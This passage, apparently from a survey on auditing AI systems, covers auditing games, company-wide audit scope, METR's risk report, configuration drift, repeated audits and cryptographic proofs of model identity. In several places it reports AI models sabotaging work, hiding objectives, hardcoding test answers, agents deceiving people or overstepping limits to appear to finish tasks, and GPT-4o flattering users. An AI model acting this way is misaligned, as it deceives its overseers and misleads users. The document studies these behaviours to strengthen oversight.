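| "Honesty steering", which alters the model's internal activity to make it more candid | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed only black-box access, but they worked because a helper model generated a wide variety of prompts. Without the helper, the auditor often ignored the tool. In two-thirds of the attempts where plain text completion was available, the auditor never used it.

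Two of the tools in the table, honesty steering and Petri summaries, made the auditor perform worse than it did with chat alone. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor chased false leads. Auditors given the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with only chat. The summaries still contained some useful evidence. With Petri, the auditor detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without it. But it detected a hidden concern about animal welfare 37 times with Petri and 60 times without.

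These figures suggest that auditors may do better to apply methods separately and pool the findings. If one auditor had used chat and another had used Petri, and their errors had been independent, at least one would have found the deference about 74% of the time and the concern for animals about 97% of the time. Both rates are higher than the better single auditor's, but the pair would also have had twice as many guesses.

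The tools for inspecting internals had mixed results. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. One problem was interpreting the tools' output. In a model that cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test answers, an interpretability tool pointed to internal activity about the formats of competitive programming problems. The auditor asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

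These results show that adding a tool does not always help, but they do not refute the earlier case for white-box access. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that a skilled human team might well outperform, and access to internals had been key in the hidden-objective game. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrowly trained models like theirs may be easier to audit than models in which bad behaviour emerged on its own.

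People can sometimes find evidence that an automated audit collected but did not bring out in its summaries. Treutlein and colleagues gave a researcher at Anthropic two hours to examine five models, three of which had learned to sabotage the company's work without hiding it. An automated auditor had produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, with scores and a summary. The researcher identified all five models correctly, while the automated auditor's averages and summaries, on their own, revealed only one of the three that had learned sabotage.

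Averaging had hidden the evidence against the other two. Suppose ten transcripts out of 2,100 score 9 out of 10 because they show sabotage, and the rest score 3 because of ordinary sloppiness. The average is 3.03, which looks no different from 3. The researcher succeeded by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. An auditor who combines evidence should therefore preserve the extreme cases instead of merging everything into one number.

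### Auditing the whole company

In all these games, the auditor is given the right model to examine. In a real audit, the company may have dozens of models, and the dangerous one may not be among those the auditor sees. Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction error* for a wrong conclusion that comes from treating one part of a company as if it represented the whole. One of the four kinds they describe is configuration drift, when a system changes after its audit.

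*Portfolio blindness* occurs when auditors examine only the most visible or best-behaved system. AI companies also run research models, previews for business partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A favourable report on the public chatbot may be accurate but still mislead readers who take it as an assessment of the whole company.

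Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe system. In the hiring example, suppose the filter passes women at 85% of the rate for men, and the scoring model then selects the remaining women at 85% of the rate for the remaining men. Each part meets the 80% criterion, but together they select women at 72% of the men's rate (0.85 × 0.85), so the system fails. In general-purpose AI, a model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat may still contribute to the same harm when software chains many small steps together. Conversely, strong controls can keep a system safe even when the model alone raises concerns.

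The fourth kind concerns security. A company may protect its public service well but leave its training systems or stored weights exposed. An auditor who tested only the public service would miss that exposure. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

The proposed remedy is to treat the whole company as the main unit of analysis. Lead auditors would examine its models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance (how people make decisions and who is responsible for what). An audit could still focus on one component if the auditors explain how their conclusion relates to the rest.

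Three years earlier, Mökander and colleagues had proposed dividing the work differently, into three layers of audit that follow a model from its developer to the products other companies build with it.

| Layer | What auditors examine | Access needed | What this layer misses alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The developer's procedures, incentives and division of responsibility | Staff, facilities, documents, and information about training | Most harms that depend on what the model does |
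| Model | Performance, robustness, information security, truthfulness and training data, before release | The model's parameters and its training data | Harms that depend on context, such as unlawful discrimination |
| Application | A product's legality and its effects on people, before and after launch | Often only inputs, outputs and public documents | The developer's other models and internal decisions |

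Each layer of auditing is meant to use findings from the others. Suppose a model audit finds that a language model misjudges text by people writing in a second language. Auditors of hiring software built on that model would check whether the software's makers had allowed for the problem. The model's developer would then receive these auditors' records of what happened to real applicants, and governance auditors would check whether the developer used them. Different firms could do the three audits, since few have experts in all three of the fields involved, which are corporate management, machine learning and employment law.

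Neither proposal covers everything in the other. Mökander and colleagues place model audits before release, so that layer could miss models that a company uses only internally, and they do not cover computing hardware separately. Brundage and colleagues concentrate on the developer, so an audit of a large AI company might not cover a small firm's hiring software. A company-wide audit is more useful to someone worried about stolen weights, and an application audit is more useful to a rejected job applicant.

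### METR's Frontier Risk Report as a worked case

In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR announced that it was moving from assessing single models to assessing whole companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, applied this approach to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as they were between February 16 and March 16. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment and run without humans knowing. It organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity.

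To assess means, METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. It also used public reports of how AI performed in real work and information from the companies about how they used agents. When progress was easy to check, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent. Coding benchmarks alone could easily have missed these weaknesses.

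To assess motive, METR collected incidents from public documents, private reports by the companies, and its own tests. It rated each incident on how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and on how much it had done to avoid detection. It also considered the incentives that the companies' training methods created. It gave little weight to benchmarks of models' tendencies or to artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour.

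Agents had cheated on a number of the long tasks they had apparently completed. Someone who saw only the scores would have overestimated the agents' ability and missed a sign of what they were willing to do. METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to finish. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

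METR counted the absence of known cases as evidence, which is reasonable if someone would probably have noticed the behaviour. Hearing of no cases cuts the odds that one has occurred by 90% if companies would detect 90% of such cases, but by only 20% if they would detect 20%.

To assess opportunity, METR examined the companies' safeguards. Overall, it judged that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. METR says the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access allowed it to reach a conclusion without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

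The assessment was broad, but its parts still shared some weaknesses. The companies supplied much of the evidence under all three headings, so an undisclosed model or incident could have distorted several parts at once. The reassuring half of the conclusion also depended heavily on limits on agents' abilities, which METR expected to ease substantially within months.

Pooling four companies also obscured differences between them. Companies could anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR tried not to invite comparisons and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Readers therefore learned about the industry but often could not tell whether a weakness was common to all four companies or limited to one. This is a problem because the worst case may matter most, as with the averaged sabotage scores.

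### More methods or more boxes to tick?

A sceptic could reply that using eight methods will only produce a report with eight sections, each marked as complete. Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that frontier auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". CDT cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of hiring tools as an example of poor design, and the law seems to have been too narrow to change much. Auditors under pressure will also tend to examine whatever is easiest to document.

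False alarms make the problem worse. If each of eight methods wrongly flags a sound system 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, at least one of them will flag 57% of sound systems. Someone has to investigate each flag, because failing every flagged system would reject most sound ones, while ignoring flags would miss real faults. In the sabotage experiment, the two harmless models also showed worrying behaviour, but the researcher looked for more examples of clear sabotage, found none, and put the chance that either was a saboteur below 50%.

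The objection is a good one against audits that start from a list of methods, but it has much less force if auditors start from the ways a claim could be false. For example, a company might claim that its models cannot reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. This could be false in several ways that another benchmark of hacking tasks would not address. The model might underperform because it recognises the test, so auditors need samples of real use. The company might have a stronger model internally, so they also need compute records and interviews. A customer's version might lack the usual filters, so they need a list of every version in use and tests of the riskiest.

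Before applying a method, auditors could also write down what result would change their conclusion. If no result would, they can skip the method and save money. Afterwards, they could report which evidence influenced their conclusion and which did not, as METR did when it discounted benchmarks of models' tendencies. Readers should be suspicious of a long report that gives every method equal weight.

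Checklists make audits easier to compare and make it harder for a company to steer auditors away from an awkward subject. Brundage and colleagues want a standard process that leaves auditors free to choose their methods and to widen the scope when they find something that warrants it. A short list of compulsory subjects, such as internal models and the security of the weights, would fit that aim better than a long list of compulsory tests. Planting flaws for the auditors to find could then test whether their chosen methods work. If a team with eight methods finds no more of the flaws than a team with three, the extra five methods probably add little.

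## Repeating audits as systems change

Even an audit that combines several methods examines a system as it was on particular days. In the invented hiring case, the selection rates cover only those six months, but an employer who reads the report a year later wants to know about the software as it is now. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) uses the term *temporal validity* for the period during which an audit result still accurately describes what users get when they call a model by name.

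Nobody can know in advance how long an audit's findings will stay valid, so a useful report includes validity conditions, the facts that must stay true for readers to keep relying on it. Brundage and colleagues suggest naming the model version, the safety configuration and the way users reach the model. Suppose the hiring company removes its employment-gap filter and a second audit finds a ratio of 0.83. The auditors could limit their new conclusion to version 4.2 of the scoring model, with no filter in front of it, for office jobs, and for six months at most.

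### What changes after an audit

Configuration drift, any change after an audit that can make its conclusion out of date, may affect:

- the weights, when the developer trains the model further or replaces it
- the system prompt, which is the standing instructions that a company gives a model before each conversation
- the filters, as when Anthropic relaunched its model Fable 5 in July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter
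- the tools and stored memories of an AI agent, which can make evidence stale, according to *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), even if the system never fails a test that it passed at release
- the routing between models, as when Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash in October 2026
- the users and uses, as when an employer screens warehouse workers with software that auditors tested on office jobs

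The Anthropic and Google examples come from company documents that Facchini collected.

An audit's conclusion can also become false even if the system and its use stay the same. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) calls for a new assessment when someone discovers or reports a new method of attack. For example, if an auditor has concluded that a model cannot reliably assist with novel cyberattacks, a newly published prompting trick could make that untrue.

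### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model behind the company's chatbot ChatGPT. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday, and late that night its staff edited the system prompt, which removed much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

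OpenAI had tested the update before launch. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each beneficial when viewed alone, had together weakened the training signal that limited sycophancy. The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain the flattery.

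An outside audit in March that found little sycophancy would have been accurate when published, inaccurate by April 25, and accurate again by April 29. An auditor who checked on one random day a month would have had about a one-in-six chance of testing the system during those five days.

### How quickly a conclusion goes out of date

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in just under a year, or about one every ten weeks. Suppose another system changes enough to undermine an audit's conclusion at random times, once every 60 days on average. The chance that no such change has occurred *t* days after the audit is *e*^(−*t*/60), which is 61% after 30 days, 50% after about 42 days, 37% after 60 days and about 0.2% after a year.

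The formula assumes that changes occur independently, at a constant average rate, and are never reversed. Real updates break all three assumptions. If a company releases its changes in bursts, the gaps between updates are longer and an audit's conclusion is more likely to remain true. If it updates on a fixed 60-day schedule, an audit completed just after an update stays current for almost 60 days and is then certain to be out of date. The GPT-4o rollback shows that a conclusion can also become true again when a company reverses a change.

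Facchini measured how much one set of audit results changed over 13 months. Language models acted as a venture-capital investor and judged identical business pitches whose founders differed only in name and university. Of the four models tested in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. Given exactly the same prompts both times, it offered founders from elite universities about €17,000 more than others in 2025 and about €13,000 more in 2026. An advantage for French names over white American ones disappeared.

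Taken together, the nine effects Facchini tracked had clearly changed (p = 0.005), though no single one passed the strictest test. The cause is unknown, and the 2025 records do not confirm which model answered. Facchini also repeated each 2026 test only once, so the normal variation from run to run is uncertain.

Some findings lasted much better than others. Every model from all five developers favoured founders from elite universities in every run. An auditor could therefore report that models of this kind favour founders from elite universities, with some confidence that this will still hold after the next update, and give a date after which the €17,000 figure should no longer be relied on.

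### Three audit cadences

Brundage and colleagues propose auditing each part of a company at a frequency that matches how fast it changes. Once or twice a year, auditors would examine what changes slowly, such as governance, safety culture, security and the rules for approving a release. Training runs, releases and serious incidents would each trigger a review of whether the company had applied its controls and made a reasonable decision. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as the model's responses, its configuration and how people use it, and alert the auditors to any departure from what they had approved. The frequency would also depend on the size of the risk and the level of assurance sought.

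Deep audits are too slow to repeat for every version of a model. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI was to take four months. If a model changes materially every 60 days on average, it has only a 14% chance of going 120 days without such a change, so an audit of that length would usually be out of date before it was finished. Auditors would do better to spend the time examining what stays the same between updates, such as how the company tests and approves changes. METR's repeated reviews of Anthropic's risk reports partly do this.

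Triggered reviews also use auditors' time better than frequent audits on fixed dates. At the same rate of change, an annual audit would describe the current system about 16% of the time. A monthly audit would do so about 79% of the time, even if it took no time to complete. Reviews triggered by each change would also reach 79% if each took two weeks, and auditors would do about six a year instead of twelve.

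That calculation optimistically assumes that auditors are told about each change at once. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle. Facchini read the public terms and documentation of six companies and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or notice of changes to it. In the two cases where the notice given before a model's retirement could be compared with the company's stated notice period, the companies gave three months instead of six. Google disclosed its October rerouting in a changelog, but the model's responses showed no sign of it. An auditor can demand notice as a term of the audit, but continuous monitoring is still needed to catch changes that the company forgets to report, hides or thinks trivial.

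### Certificates that lapse

Readers can't tell from an audit report alone whether it is out of date. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose "live certification", in which the company keeps an up-to-date record of the conditions behind its certificate. After a material change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until auditors had reviewed the change. If the hiring company replaced its scoring model, for example, a public register could change the certificate's status from "valid" to "under review", and employers would know not to rely on the old ratio. A simpler certificate would expire on a fixed date.

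A company might put off a useful update to keep its certificate. OpenAI's emergency edit to the system prompt changed the configuration, but the company should not have had to wait for an auditor that Sunday night. A sensible rule would let companies make urgent safety fixes first and have them reviewed afterwards.

Older fields already require organisations to keep meeting conditions after they are certified. In information security, a certified organisation must manage changes itself, by maintaining its controls continuously and correcting weaknesses when conditions change. In aviation, an organisation must apply to the authority to amend its approval or certificate if a change in the organisation or its activities means that it no longer meets the requirements.

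An AI company could handle routine updates under procedures that auditors had already examined, and seek a new review before a larger change, such as letting a chatbot operate users' computers. But AI companies may update their systems far more often than firms in other regulated industries do, and a model's behaviour can shift subtly or gradually, so it may be hard to tell that a system no longer meets its requirements.

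### What counts as a material change

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on which changes should trigger recertification. The easiest rule to enforce would require it after certain kinds of change, such as any change to the weights. But that rule would apply equally to a trivial adjustment and a new model, and it would miss a change in who uses the system. A rule that relied on the developer's expectations would have failed for GPT-4o.

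It seems better to measure the effect of each change by rerunning a fixed set of tests, and to review the system if the results move too far. The results have to be compared with those of the version the auditors examined. If the hiring company compared each version only with the previous one, and could lower the ratio by 0.02 without a review, two updates could take it from 0.83 to 0.79, below the 80% criterion.

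The threshold can't be too tight either, because models vary by chance. In one of Facchini's runs, a model's preference for elite universities was more than 50% larger in the second half of the run than in the first. The tests also have to cover the right outcomes. A test of only the amounts given to funded founders would have found an improvement in DeepSeek's newer model, because founders from elite universities received about €9,000 more than others, down from €30,000 with the older model. But the gap between the two groups in the share who received any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points.

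The definition of a material change largely determines how long a certificate lasts. If material changes come every 60 days, a certificate has almost no chance of lasting a year. Under a looser definition that counts only one change a year on average, a certificate for the same system has a 37% chance. Auditors should therefore set the definition before the audit starts, and not leave it to the company.

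### Announced and unannounced audits

Regular audits can miss problems if the company knows when they are coming. Makofske (2020), in *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, studied Las Vegas casinos, hotels and shopping malls where health inspectors often check several restaurants in one visit. The first restaurant gets little warning, but the others probably hear that an inspector is in the building. Makofske compared different visits to the same restaurant and found that inspectors recorded 31% more critical violations when they checked it first. The difference was concentrated in violations that staff could fix quickly.

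Preparing for an audit can lead to lasting improvements. Devkaran and O’Farrell (2015), in *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures*, followed 27 measures at a hospital in Abu Dhabi before and after an accreditation survey. In the year before the survey, 74% of the measures improved significantly. Performance dipped just afterwards, but three years later it was still around 90%, some 20 percentage points above its starting level. Because the study covered only one hospital and had no comparison group, the survey may not account for all of the improvement.

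The evidence for surprise visits is mixed. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety* cites a Danish trial in which unannounced hospital surveys were no better at detecting quality problems than announced ones. Perhaps this is because a hospital cannot fix its main problems before an announced survey, whereas a kitchen can quickly throw out spoiled food.

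An AI company can change a system prompt overnight, as OpenAI did, and could tighten a filter or reroute requests just as fast. It cannot quickly retrain a model or create a safety culture. Unannounced audits are therefore most valuable for testing the system that customers use, while advance notice does less to weaken interviews and governance reviews.

Even a surprise inspection changes behaviour once the inspectors arrive. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) studied unannounced inspections of American hospitals and found that 7.03% of patients admitted during inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in other weeks, as Healthcare Dive reported. AI auditors can partly avoid this problem by testing the public product through ordinary accounts, so that the company never learns of the audit. They would still need a way to check which model had answered.

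Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, compared fixed and random inspection dates mathematically. They found that fixed dates are best when the inspector mainly wants information, and random dates are best when the main aim is to keep the firm working hard. Random inspections are equally likely at any moment, however recent the last one was. If they come every 60 days on average, a company that switches off an expensive filter for 30 days has a 39% chance of an audit during that time. If audits come exactly every 60 days, the company can switch the filter off for the 30 days after each one with no risk of an audit.

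### Scarce experts and dull routine

Frequent audits also require many people. Apollo's pilot took six people four months, or 24 person-months. Repeating it after every material change, six times a year, would take 12 people working full-time to check four claims about one company. Doing the same for five companies would take 60 people, a large share of a field that had only a few hundred at the start of 2026.

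Software can do much of the repetition once experts have designed a test. One of Facchini's runs sent 5,400 requests to a Claude model in 66 minutes, fast enough to repeat every night. But a daily check with a 1% false-alarm rate raises three or four false alarms a year for each thing it measures, and someone has to investigate them. In the GPT-4o case, only human testers noticed anything odd before launch, which suggests that automated tests alone are not enough.

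Cheaper checks may also lead companies to relax their standards. In another paper, Makofske found that inspectors detected 41% fewer violations in virtual inspections. When they returned in person, they found 28% more violations than the average before virtual inspections began, which suggests that standards had slipped in the meantime.

People who repeat the same audit can become less observant. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2014) found that Florida inspectors who were new to a restaurant tended to report 27% more violations than those who had been there before. They attributed the gap partly to inspectors paying closer attention on a first visit and partly to restaurants learning what a particular inspector cared about. An AI company could likewise learn which tests its auditors favour and prepare for them.

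Replacing the whole audit team for each round would waste the months its members spent learning how the company works. The team could instead add one or two newcomers each round and let them choose some of the tests.

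## Making audit results checkable by others

Repeated audits keep a conclusion up to date, but readers still have to trust the auditors. A regulator or a customer may want to check a result independently, which can mean checking four different things: whether the auditors tested the model people now use, whether they ran the tests as they described, whether anyone withheld something relevant, and whether the conclusion follows from the evidence.

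A result can pass some of these checks and fail others. In the invented hiring case, the company's first figures described the software employers were using, and the arithmetic behind the ratio of 0.83 was correct. But the company had left out 250 filtered applicants, so the conclusion was wrong. Statistics and cryptography can help a lot in confirming which model answered and how a test ran, but they help much less in revealing missing evidence or bad reasoning.

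### Records, reruns and second auditors

The simplest way to make audit results checkable is to keep a complete record of each test. For a language model, this includes the exact prompts, the system prompt, the model version, every response, and the program or instructions used to grade the responses. It also includes settings such as the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. If auditors keep only the final score, nobody can later tell whether a surprising result came from the model, the prompts or the grading.

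A reader with the full record can redo the grading without access to the model. Someone who thinks the auditors were too generous can apply a stricter rule to the same responses and see whether the conclusion changes. Regrading takes little work, but the reader still has to trust that the responses are genuine.

Rerunning the tests removes that doubt if the same model still exists, but Facchini found that a year later it often doesn't. A company that wants others to be able to check an audit therefore has to keep the audited version, with its filters and system prompt, for as long as anyone relies on the report.

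When the evidence is confidential, a second auditor can check the results for readers, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Readers then depend on two organisations instead of one, which is an improvement if the second auditor chooses which tests to repeat.

Even honest auditors with the same model will get slightly different results, because chance affects a model's answers. Suppose one auditor finds that a model answers 50% of a set of dangerous questions, and another later finds 52%. To tell whether the true rate has changed by that much, they need a large sample. At the usual 5% significance level, and with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power), the number of answers needed from each system is about

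n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 9,800.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The middle term measures how much yes-or-no answers vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small differences take many answers to detect. About 385 answers from each system are enough to tell 50% from 60%. With 800 answers from each, the auditors could reliably detect only gaps of about seven percentage points or more.

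### Testing whether two models are the same

An identity test needs far fewer answers than a pass rate does, because it can use the whole text of each answer instead of only whether the answer passed.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents such a test for models hosted by companies that didn't develop them. Anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama models, but the larger ones need expensive hardware, so many customers pay a host to run them. A host can save money by quantizing the model, which means storing each weight less precisely. It might also fine-tune the model or add a watermark, a statistical pattern in the text that identifies it later. All of these change the model's answers, and the host may not tell customers.

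The auditor sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted reference copy of the model, and collects several answers to each prompt from both. The auditor then counts the positions where two answers to the same prompt have the same token, and averages these counts separately for pairs of reference answers, pairs of host answers, and pairs with one answer from each. The distance between the two systems is the sum of the first two averages minus twice the third.

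Suppose the answers are 50 tokens long. On average, two reference answers match at 12 positions, two of the host's answers match at 16, and a reference answer matches a host's answer at 11. The distance before scaling is 12 + 16 − (2 × 11) = 6. If both systems ran the same model in the same way, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

To find out whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the auditor can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups, and calculate the distance between the groups. Repeating this about 1,000 times shows what distances chance produces. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the systems differ.

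In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a fragment of a Wikipedia article, with an average of ten answers per prompt. With 250 answers per system, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions, but it was much weaker against the mildest quantization they tried. The test detected nearly every substitution of a completely different model, although its power fell to about 75% for some pairs of Llama models.

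They then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies in the summer of 2024, where an endpoint is one model as offered by one company. Eleven differed from the weights Meta released. The test would wrongly flag at most about one faithful endpoint in 100, so chance cannot explain eleven mismatches. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo did. Each test of an endpoint cost at most $1.

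Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and its endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses the connection and states that the researchers shared no results with any of the companies before publication. They also released their code and a million model answers, which is stronger reassurance than the disclosure alone because a suspicious reader can rerun the analysis.

A failed test shows that the answers differ, but not that they are worse. On programming problems, hosts whose answers were further apart tended to differ more in accuracy, but the relationship was only moderate. A customer might accept a slightly different model at a lower price, but an auditor has to be stricter, because a safety conclusion about the version tested may not hold for another.

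A passed test is harder to interpret than a failed one. If a host sends only some requests to a cheaper model, the distance shrinks with the square of that share. Substituting the cheaper model for 10% of requests produces 1% of the distance that complete substitution would, and 250 answers are very unlikely to reveal it. A model that behaves differently only after a rare phrase would also pass, unless a prompt contained the phrase. A dishonest host could also recognise the test prompts and answer those with the genuine model.

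*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. It combined the test with a separate method of fingerprinting models, and their results broadly agreed. One service's supposed GPT-5 differed detectably from OpenAI's own on mathematics and science questions. The paper warns that a pass does not certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

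Outsiders cannot run a closed model's weights to get reference answers. Auditors can instead use the answers they collected during the audit as the reference and later compare the public service's answers with them. This works only if the company gave the auditors the same model it gave its customers.

### A cryptographic audit, step by step

Cryptography can show that later answers came from the audited model without revealing its weights. For example, a company could prove how version 4.2 of its hiring model scores a set of test résumés.

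First, the company publishes a commitment to the weights, which ties it to one version of the model without revealing it. To make the commitment, the company combines the weights with a secret random number and puts the result through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing a single weight would produce a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly find a second file that produces the same one. The random number prevents outsiders from confirming a guess about the weights. Auditors can protect their own records in the same way by publishing a hash of the model's responses on the day they finish.

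The auditor supplies 1,000 résumés only after the company has committed to a model, because a company that saw them first could commit to a model trained to do well on them.

Next, the company runs the model, calculates the score, and produces a zero-knowledge proof. Such a proof shows that a calculation is correct while revealing nothing about its secret inputs beyond what the result reveals. Here, it shows that weights matching the published commitment give this score on these résumés.

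To produce the proof, the company's software breaks the calculation into simple conditions that a correct run must satisfy. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of finding the larger of two numbers, *a* and *b*, which neural networks do often. If the answer is *c*, then (*c* − *a*) × (*c* − *b*) must equal zero, and neither *c* − *a* nor *c* − *b* may be negative. When *a* is 3 and *b* is 7, only *c* = 7 meets both conditions. An answer of 8 fails because 5 × 1 is not zero, and an answer of 3 fails because 3 − 7 is negative.

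Running a large model involves a huge number of such conditions, and publishing the numbers in them would expose the weights. The software instead encodes the numbers as polynomials and reveals only a few values at random points, with extra randomness to hide the rest. A few values are enough to check the calculation because two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If the degree is a billion and the software picks a point at random from 2^128 options, a false calculation has less than one chance in 10^29 of passing that check. Real systems are more complicated, but this is why a short proof can cover a very long calculation.

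Audits use a kind of proof called a zkSNARK, in which a hash function chooses the random points. Nobody needs to exchange messages with the company, so an employer or a journalist can check the same proof years later.

Finally, the company can attach a proof to an answer it gives a customer. If the proof matches the commitment from the audit, the customer knows that the audited weights produced the answer.

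The proof has to cover every step that affects the score. If a second language model graded the first one's answers, the company must also commit to the grader and prove that it ran correctly. Otherwise the proof does not cover the grades. The same applies to filters and system prompts. For example, a commitment to the weights alone would not have changed when Anthropic gave Fable 5 a new filter.

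### From small classifiers to a 400-billion-parameter model

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to prove that a model with fixed, private weights reached a stated accuracy or fairness score on public test data. The paper demonstrated the method on a range of real models and described a system that could handle any standard neural network, though the amount of computation needed varied widely.

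Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also wanted to prove how a developer had trained a model. Under their protocol, ZkAudit, the developer commits to every item of training data and uses a public source of random numbers to fix the order of training. The developer then proves each training step and commits to the final weights. Outsiders can later ask for any calculation on the data and weights, and the developer returns the answer with a proof. For example, a photographer could learn whether the training set contains images similar to their own without seeing anyone else's.

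The models tested were a simple film recommender and image classifiers with a few million parameters, all tiny by current standards. For the largest classifier, proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision, but checking the proof took only about a hundredth of a second. Such proofs are useful to the public because they are quick to check, and the company does almost all the computation.

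The cost of an audit depended heavily on the question. The developer could prove where a film ranked among the recommender's suggestions to within five percentage points with 600 samples, for $0.42. Narrowing the error to one point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. A copyright check on 1,020 flower pictures cost $108. The most expensive audit, at $8,456, measured how the recommendations would change if the developer altered the inputs or settings, which required training the recommender twice and proving both runs.

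The paper compares that last figure with the $13 million average cost of auditing an S&P 500 company. The comparison is misleading because the first cost is for answering a single question about a small film recommender, while the second is for auditing a large company's entire accounts.

For years, proofs required too much computation to be practical for large language models. Gao and colleagues dismissed the approach in 2024, citing an earlier system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image classifier. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reported that the best proofs were still thousands of times slower than running the model. In April, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) described them as prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters.

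*Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype for proving which AI model produced an answer. Anthropic and outside researchers built it and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, which is more than 5,000 times as fast.

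Much of FlashProve's speed comes from Maverick's mixture-of-experts design and from batching, according to Razzaq (2026) in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for any one token, so the proof has to cover only those. FlashProve proves answers in batches after the model has finished generating them. It runs at about 111 tokens a second for a batch of 24 requests, but only 17 for a single request.

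Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the other resource requirements. The company needs about 39 minutes to produce a commitment, which then covers roughly 16 million requests. Each proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Proving an answer takes about 72 times as much GPU time as producing it normally, or 94 times under the heaviest load tested.

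Generating these proofs is affordable for an audit. If each of the 1,000 résumés and its score filled a 1,024-token request, one H100 GPU could prove all the results in about two hours and 35 minutes. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that would cost about $8. To check every result, a reader would have to download nearly 19 gigabytes of proofs and spend almost five hours verifying them on one machine. The reader could instead check a random sample.

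Proving every answer from a popular chatbot would be far too expensive, but customers could ask for proofs at random. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add only about 7% to the GPU time. If a host secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of its answers, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution. The host must not know in advance which answers customers will check, and customers have to treat a missing proof as a failure. Unlike the statistical test, this method works against a host that substitutes a cheaper model only occasionally.

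FlashProve's biggest limitation for frontier audits is that each request can contain at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words including the prompt. That is enough for a résumé, but an AI agent attempting a long hacking task may read and write hundreds of times as much. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the firm Attestable had claimed proofs for 16,000-token sequences from a 31-billion-parameter model. But by August 12, the firm had published nothing that would let others rerun its benchmarks.

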